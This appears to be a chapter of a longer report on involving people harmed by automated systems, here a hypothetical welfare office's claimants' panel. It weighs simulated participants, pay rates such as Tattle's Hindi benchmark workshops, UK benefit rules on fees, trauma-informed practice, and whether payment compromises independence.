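In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants in AI development, psychology and user research with simulated ones. The proposals' aims included cutting costs and making data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues argue that substitution conflicts with the reasons for involving people, which they identify as representation, inclusion and understanding. A simulated participant can't withdraw from the study, benefit from a better system or complain about a broken promise.

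Later tests suggest that a model's accuracy depends heavily on the information it has about the person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook it two weeks later. The result is impressive, but it relied on more than 2,000 hours of interviews with real people.

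Models did worse when given only a demographic label. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When the models were prompted to answer as a member of a group, their answers were often closer to how outsiders imagine that group than to how its members describe themselves, and they varied too little. For a panel of claimants, this could remove disagreements the office needed to hear.

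Newer models may imitate people better, which would weaken the objection about accuracy but not the one about power. The office could still question a thousand simulated claimants about its software without any real claimant finding out that the software exists. A more defensible use is to test a questionnaire on a model first, so that people who have been falsely accused don't have to struggle with badly written questions.

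## Pay, time and emotional cost

Even a well-written questionnaire takes time to answer, and a seat on a claimants' panel takes much more. Suppose the welfare office holds a monthly panel meeting on a weekday afternoon and doesn't pay members. Each meeting takes four hours, including travel. A retired member with a bus pass gives up only her time. Another member, who earns £13 an hour in a shop, loses £52 in wages and spends £36 on childcare and £5 on the bus. A year of meetings costs her £1,116, not counting any change in her benefits.

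People without spare time and savings are more likely to drop out of an unpaid panel, so the panel gradually comes to consist of people who have both, even if the organisers never excluded anyone.

Some burdens of taking part are harder to compensate. A member who speaks little English can't follow the discussion without an interpreter. If a member describes the accusation against her in public, her landlord or employer may hear about it. She may also relive the experience each time she talks about it.

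Public bodies in British health research have detailed rules for paying members of the public who advise them, and a welfare office could borrow many of these rules. *Policy for payments arising from the involvement of the public* (2026), by the Health Research Authority (HRA), says the fees are meant to open the work to everyone, "not only people who can afford to work for free". The HRA also pays for travel and support workers, and up to £9 an hour for childcare outside London. *Guidance on payment for public partners*, by the Medical Research Council (MRC), allows for interpreters if both sides agree beforehand, and for advances to people who can't pay expenses themselves.

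Even these rules leave people out. The HRA reimburses childcare only with an invoice, so it pays for a childminder but not for a grandmother who takes a day off work. HRA staff acknowledge that this disadvantages communities that rely on relatives for care and are already less well represented in research, but they have not found a solution.

### Two datasets from Tattle

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) is a study of Tattle, an Indian civic technology group that builds datasets and tools to counter online abuse. Tattle tried to pay people properly for knowledge they had gained through harm. The lead researcher followed its work for eight months in 2024, mostly online, and the study drew on 12 interviews with contributors and staff. She also helped Tattle develop its principles for pay and for governing the datasets, so she was studying decisions she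 had influenced.

The first dataset lists more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, and software can use it to filter abuse. In weekly one-hour sessions, eight to ten people from four feminist media organisations added terms and recorded how severe each one was and whom it targeted. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested "profession" as a new category.

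The second is a safety benchmark of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing how language models handle hate and sex-related crimes. ML Commons, a consortium of companies and universities, funded it as a pilot. Tattle recruited 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, who had experienced such harm or worked closely with victims. They wrote and discussed prompts in six 90-minute online workshops, and argued for widening "sex-related crimes" to "sexual violence".

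Tattle paid every contributor to the benchmark 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the Indian industry rate. That came to 1,800 rupees per workshop. If all 23 had attended all six workshops, the bill would have been:

| | Tattle's rate | Industry rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one workshop | 1,800 rupees | 180 rupees |
| One person, six workshops | 10,800 rupees | 1,080 rupees |
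| 23 people, six workshops | 248,400 rupees (about $2,800) | 24,840 rupees (about $280) |

Attendance was lower than Tattle had budgeted for, so Tattle shared out the remaining money as an extra 932 rupees per workshop. This raised the actual rate to about 1,820 rupees an hour, or 15 times the industry rate. The top-up came from unspent money, so it should not be counted in the maximum bill.

The totals also leave out staff time and counselling, but $2,800 is still modest for 207 hours of expert work. Funders nevertheless considered the approach expensive because they could compare it with much cheaper suppliers. At full attendance, contributors' pay would have come to about 124 rupees per prompt, compared with 12 at the industry rate. A data worker who had founded her own firm told the researchers that new companies quote very low prices to win contracts, so those that pay fairly lose out.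 Tattle won its funding only as a pilot and doubted that anyone would pay for a larger dataset made the same way.

Most contributors were satisfied with the pay and said the purpose mattered more to them. One, an assistant professor, described the money as "like a gift or a prize" and acknowledged that her financial position let her see it that way. A technology policy consultant who had worked on an earlier project turned this one down because she expected higher pay. People who accepted a rate are less likely to complain about it, and some contributors may have been reluctant to criticise the pay to someone who was helping to run the project. The interviews show that purpose motivated those who took part, but not that a lower rate would have attracted the same people.

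### Why control was harder to share

Tattle could settle pay once it had a budget, but questions about who controlled the datasets would continue for years. Slurs change, so somebody has to keep the list of them up to date. Social media companies could use the list to improve their moderation, and Tattle had to decide whether to charge companies that had long neglected Indian users. It also had to consider whether contributors should share any income, and whether they could later withdraw their work or forbid particular uses.

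Most contributors didn't want to make these decisions. They considered dealings with technology companies outside their expertise and thought the project's leaders should handle them. Some didn't see online abuse as a pressing problem. Tattle's research lead recalled that journalists who had faced physical violence asked why anyone was working on it.

Contributors who expressed a view usually favoured giving platforms the data if it might protect people. One conceded that this was unfair but thought the companies would do nothing on their own. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that another contributor, who had previously worked with Tattle as a researcher, was an exception. She questioned the benchmark's licence and wanted more independent control.

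Tattle had a changing group of contributors, limited money and little demand for shared control. It could have paid a few contributors to learn about licensing and serve for a fixed term, as a company pays its directors. That might have produced a functioning committee, but its members would have had to represent people who had shown little interest in electing them. Tattle had not settled the matter when the study ended.

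Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that better data may reduce future harm but can't remedy past harm unless those affected can hold the platforms to account. They cite a review of Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which expert organisations report dangerous content. Some of the partners carried out the review and found that they bore much of the work and risk without any commitment from Meta to act on their reports.

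### Ways of paying

Tattle used three methods of payment across its projects and considered a fourth. Each rewards something different.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | An earlier Tattle project in which people labelled about 8,000 tweets | People can work at their own pace | Careful work earns less per hour, and discussion earns nothing |
| Per hour or session | Tattle's benchmark workshops | Someone who talks but writes no prompts still gets paid | Reading beforehand is unpaid unless the organiser counts it |
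| To an organisation | Tattle's payments to the four media organisations | The organisation can handle the paperwork | The money may not reach the person who did the work |
| Royalties | An option Tattle discussed for the slur list | Contributors share in later income | They get nothing if the data are free or nobody buys them |
| Salary | Members of the public employed on health research teams | Regular income and employment rights | Payroll rules shut some people out |

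Workers are normally paid per task on online labour platforms, where companies buy much of the work that goes into training AI. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gave 16 of these platforms a score out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, based on company documents, evidence from managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. Three platforms scored 8, but eight scored 2 or less, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer and Microworkers, which scored 0.

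Only four platforms met the standard for paying at least the local minimum wage, and seven met the standard for paying promptly for all completed work. None earned the point for collective bargaining. Fairwork withholds a point when it finds too little evidence to award it, so a missing point doesn't prove a violation. An awarded point may reflect a new policy more than a change in what people earn. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, raised its score from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Even so, the ratings suggest that a project that pays the market rate may pay less than the minimum wage.

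Hourly and daily rates avoid some of these problems, but organisers still have to count the hours honestly. The MRC pays £27.50 an hour for short activities and £165 for a full day with preparation. The HRA also pays £165 a day, which covers any reading beforehand. A panel member who spent seven hours at a meeting and eight hours preparing would earn £11 an hour, less than the adult minimum wage. The HRA does ask people to get in touch before they spend much longer than planned. Organisers can also combine methods. Those who ran the feminicide annotation workshops, for example, paid both fixed fees and bonuses.

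Data Workers' Inquiry paid 25 people who label data or moderate content, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, to research their own working conditions (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025, *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*). Each worked for 50 to 70 hours over two to three months at €35 an hour, the wage of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany. Each person therefore earned between €1,750 and €2,450, and the total for all 25 would be about €44,000 to €61,000.

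Workers in the Data Workers' Inquiry had more control than most paid participants. They chose their own questions, managed budgets for interviews and artists, and owned what they produced. The 21 results include podcasts, comics and an animated film. On the project's website, its lead recalls that funders were hard to find, especially because workers would be free to name the companies exploiting them.

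The organisers wrote the account of their own project, so it is stronger evidence that the arrangement is possible than that it works better than others. They also selected people who were already involved in organising workers. Everyone earned the same rate, but Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that what people had to give up to take part varied enormously.

Paying an organisation makes sense when its staff do the work in their paid hours. But if a charity sends a salaried employee to the welfare panel alongside a claimant whom the office harmed, the claimant may be the only unpaid person there unless the office pays them too.

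Royalties suit work that keeps its value, such as a dataset, better than they suit the work of a panel that decides on compensation, because nobody sells the panel's decisions. Like royalties, Mushkani's participation credits reward residents later for work they did earlier.

A salary suits someone who works on a project every week, but it can change their legal position. According to Health and Care Research Wales' *Payment for Public Involvement in Health and Care Research* (2023), people in Britain who attend a focus group or comment on documents are usually not employees, but someone who becomes a full and equal member of a research team may be, depending on their role and who controls the work. An organisation that gives people a larger role may therefore have to put them on its payroll, which can exclude people without a bank account or the right to work in the country.

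### When a fee causes trouble

People on benefits can lose much of what an organisation pays them. Under Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, people with children or a health condition that limits their work have a monthly allowance they can earn before their benefit falls. Shelter, a housing charity, gives the current allowance as £427 for those who get help with housing costs and £710 for those who don't. Other claimants have no allowance. *Paying people who receive benefits* (2021), by the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), explains that the benefit falls by 55p for every £1 earned above the allowance.

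Suppose the welfare office pays two claimants £165 each for a day on the panel, and neither has other earnings that month. One is a mother who gets help with her rent, and she keeps the full £165. The other has no children or health condition, so his benefit falls by £90.75 and he is £74.25 better off.

Other benefits have a fixed earnings limit. People on new style Employment and Support Allowance, which supports those too ill to work, can earn up to £203.50 a week, according to Citizens Advice's *Work you can do while getting new style ESA*. One day on the panel is within the limit, but two in the same week could exceed it. Under the rules SCIE describes, officials can average payments over a longer period, but they may also stop the benefit during a review that takes months. Claimants must also declare the work on an official form. They could lose the benefit if the work doesn't meet the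 conditions, according to the government's page for the *Employment and Support Allowance permitted work form* (2017).

Even someone who follows the rules can get into difficulty. SCIE warns that officials sometimes take a high fee as proof that a person is fit for work, or count reimbursed expenses as earnings. They may also decide that someone needs less care because she attended a meeting, even though a support worker brought her there.

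Paying participants through payroll can also put their benefits at risk. An employer has to ask the tax office for a tax code, and the tax office shares information with the benefits office. SCIE says officials who see the request will assume that the person has found a job, and stop their benefits. If the claimant with the wrongful £3,000 debt joined a panel to help put things right, her fee could lead to another false accusation.

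Before anyone starts, an organisation can reduce these risks by paying for independent benefits advice and giving each person a letter for the benefits office. The letter can describe the work as "service user involvement", the official phrase, because the rules ignore expenses for such work and don't count a fee that someone turns down. The rules cover consultation about social security, so a welfare panel should qualify, but a private company's panel on hiring software might not. The organisation can also buy train tickets itself, record expenses separately from fees and let people accept a smaller fee.

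Tax is simpler for most people, but it still involves paperwork. The HRA normally deducts no tax, so contributors have to work out whether they owe any. Vouchers also count as income, according to HRA guidance for contributors.

Payment rules and checks can also be a barrier. The HRA pays only into an account in the person's own name, which is difficult for some young people. It has no system for giving vouchers to asylum seekers, who can't easily receive payments. Health and Care Research Wales' *Guidance for paying Public Contributors* (2025) suggests asking people who claim the cost of care to prove that they are carers, with documents such as a carer's ID card or a letter about their benefits. Someone the state has wrongly accused of fraud may not want to hand over more proof to recover £20.

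HRA's *New guidance for organisations on payment for public involvement* also identifies slow payment as a key barrier to taking part. The HRA now aims to pay within 30 days of receiving a correct claim, but its staff recognise that this can be too long for people on low incomes. Claimants also have to fill in a spreadsheet, which is hard to do on a phone. When the HRA works through a community organisation, that organisation may be able to refund expenses in cash on the day, which the HRA can't do itself.

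### Trauma-informed practice

Taking part harms some people's health. For Data Workers' Inquiry, Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator in Kenya, interviewed other migrant women about gender-based violence and their dependence on work visas. Going back over the accounts retraumatised her. In response, the organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other researchers.

Trauma-informed practice tries to prevent such harm. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (2014) defines a trauma-informed organisation as one that realises how widespread trauma is, recognises its signs, responds by changing its policies and practices, and resists retraumatising people. It treats everyone this way, so nobody has to disclose what happened to them first.

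The welfare office could apply the idea to its panel in six steps, several of which come from Tattle and Data Workers' Inquiry:

1. **Use what people have already said.** With claimants' permission, staff read their appeals and complaints first, so that nobody has to start again from the beginning.
2. **Explain what will happen.** The invitation says what the meeting will cover, who will attend and who will see the notes. People choose whether to speak, write or send someone else.
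3. **Arrange support early.** A counsellor independent of the office is available from the first day. Tattle offered counselling to everyone who worked on the benchmark.
4. **Limit exposure.** Tattle held sessions no more than once a week, for 90 minutes at most, and opened the documents only during sessions. People worked in groups, so nobody had to read abuse alone.
5. **Let people stop.** Anyone can skip a subject or leave early without losing her fee.
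6. **Follow up.** Counselling continues after the last meeting, and people can correct or withdraw their words before publication. The office tells them what it changed as a result.

Data Workers' Inquiry also tried to reduce how often workers had to repeat their stories by publishing their work in forms that journalists and teachers could use without another interview. Lawyers checked each piece before publication, and the organisers disguised voices and names where workers wanted this.

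Some evidence supports individual steps. Tattle made discussion a larger part of its workshops after earlier contributors commented on what the work had been like, and this let people contribute without handling the documents. But Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did not measure whether this change reduced contributors' distress. Ranta's experience shows that support was necessary, but not how much the therapist helped.

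*Does It Hurt to Ask?* (Jaffe et al., 2015) combined results from more than 70,000 research participants and found that questions about trauma can cause some immediate distress, though generally not extreme distress. Most participants found taking part a positive experience and did not regret it. This is a good reason not to exclude survivors for their own protection, but it is weaker evidence about a claimants' panel, because answering a researcher's questions once is different from spending a year negotiating with the office that accused you.

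Counselling also can't remove distress that the process itself keeps causing. Detroit's exhausted campaigners needed an answer, though a therapist might also have helped them to cope.

### Does pay buy agreement?

A claimant who earns £165 a day for sitting on a welfare office's panel may hesitate to tell the office to scrap its software, particularly if the office decides who stays on the panel. Critics of payment also fear that people who once came to help one another will begin to come for the money. Miceli and colleagues list "transactional relationships" among the risks of their own method.

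There is experimental evidence that payment can discourage people from helping. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) invited people in Sweden to become blood donors and offered some of them about $7. The offer cut the number of women willing to donate by almost half but had no significant effect on men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the effect disappeared. But $7 is a token sum, and agreeing to become a donor doesn't cost anyone a day's wages. Payment can enable people to take part when they already want to but couldn't afford to attend unpaid.

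The few examples from paid projects don't suggest that paying participants reliably makes them agree. One researcher on Data Workers' Inquiry, which draws on Marxist ideas, openly supported neoliberal economic policies while the project was paying them. Tattle's most persistent critic on licensing was one of its paid contributors. But neither person depended on the project as a claimant depends on a welfare office, so these cases are only mildly reassuring.

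Being paid didn't stop Ranta from acting in solidarity with other workers either. During her inquiry, she learned that other migrant data workers were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs. She began to organise help, and the project and its allies set up a fund that paid for new passports and tickets home for 11 women.

A panel's independence depends more on the terms of payment than on whether its members are paid. Without pay, decisions are left to people who can afford to attend, and they may have their own reasons to please the office, such as a charity's hope of a grant. The HRA offers everyone the same amount for the same activity, states it in advance and lets people turn it down. The welfare office could go further by having an independent body choose and pay the members.

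Panel members would still have a conflict of interest, because persuading the office to scrap the software might end their meetings and the income from them. The office could avoid this by funding the panel for a fixed term, whatever the panel recommends, and using any meetings left after the software is scrapped to check that people get their money back.
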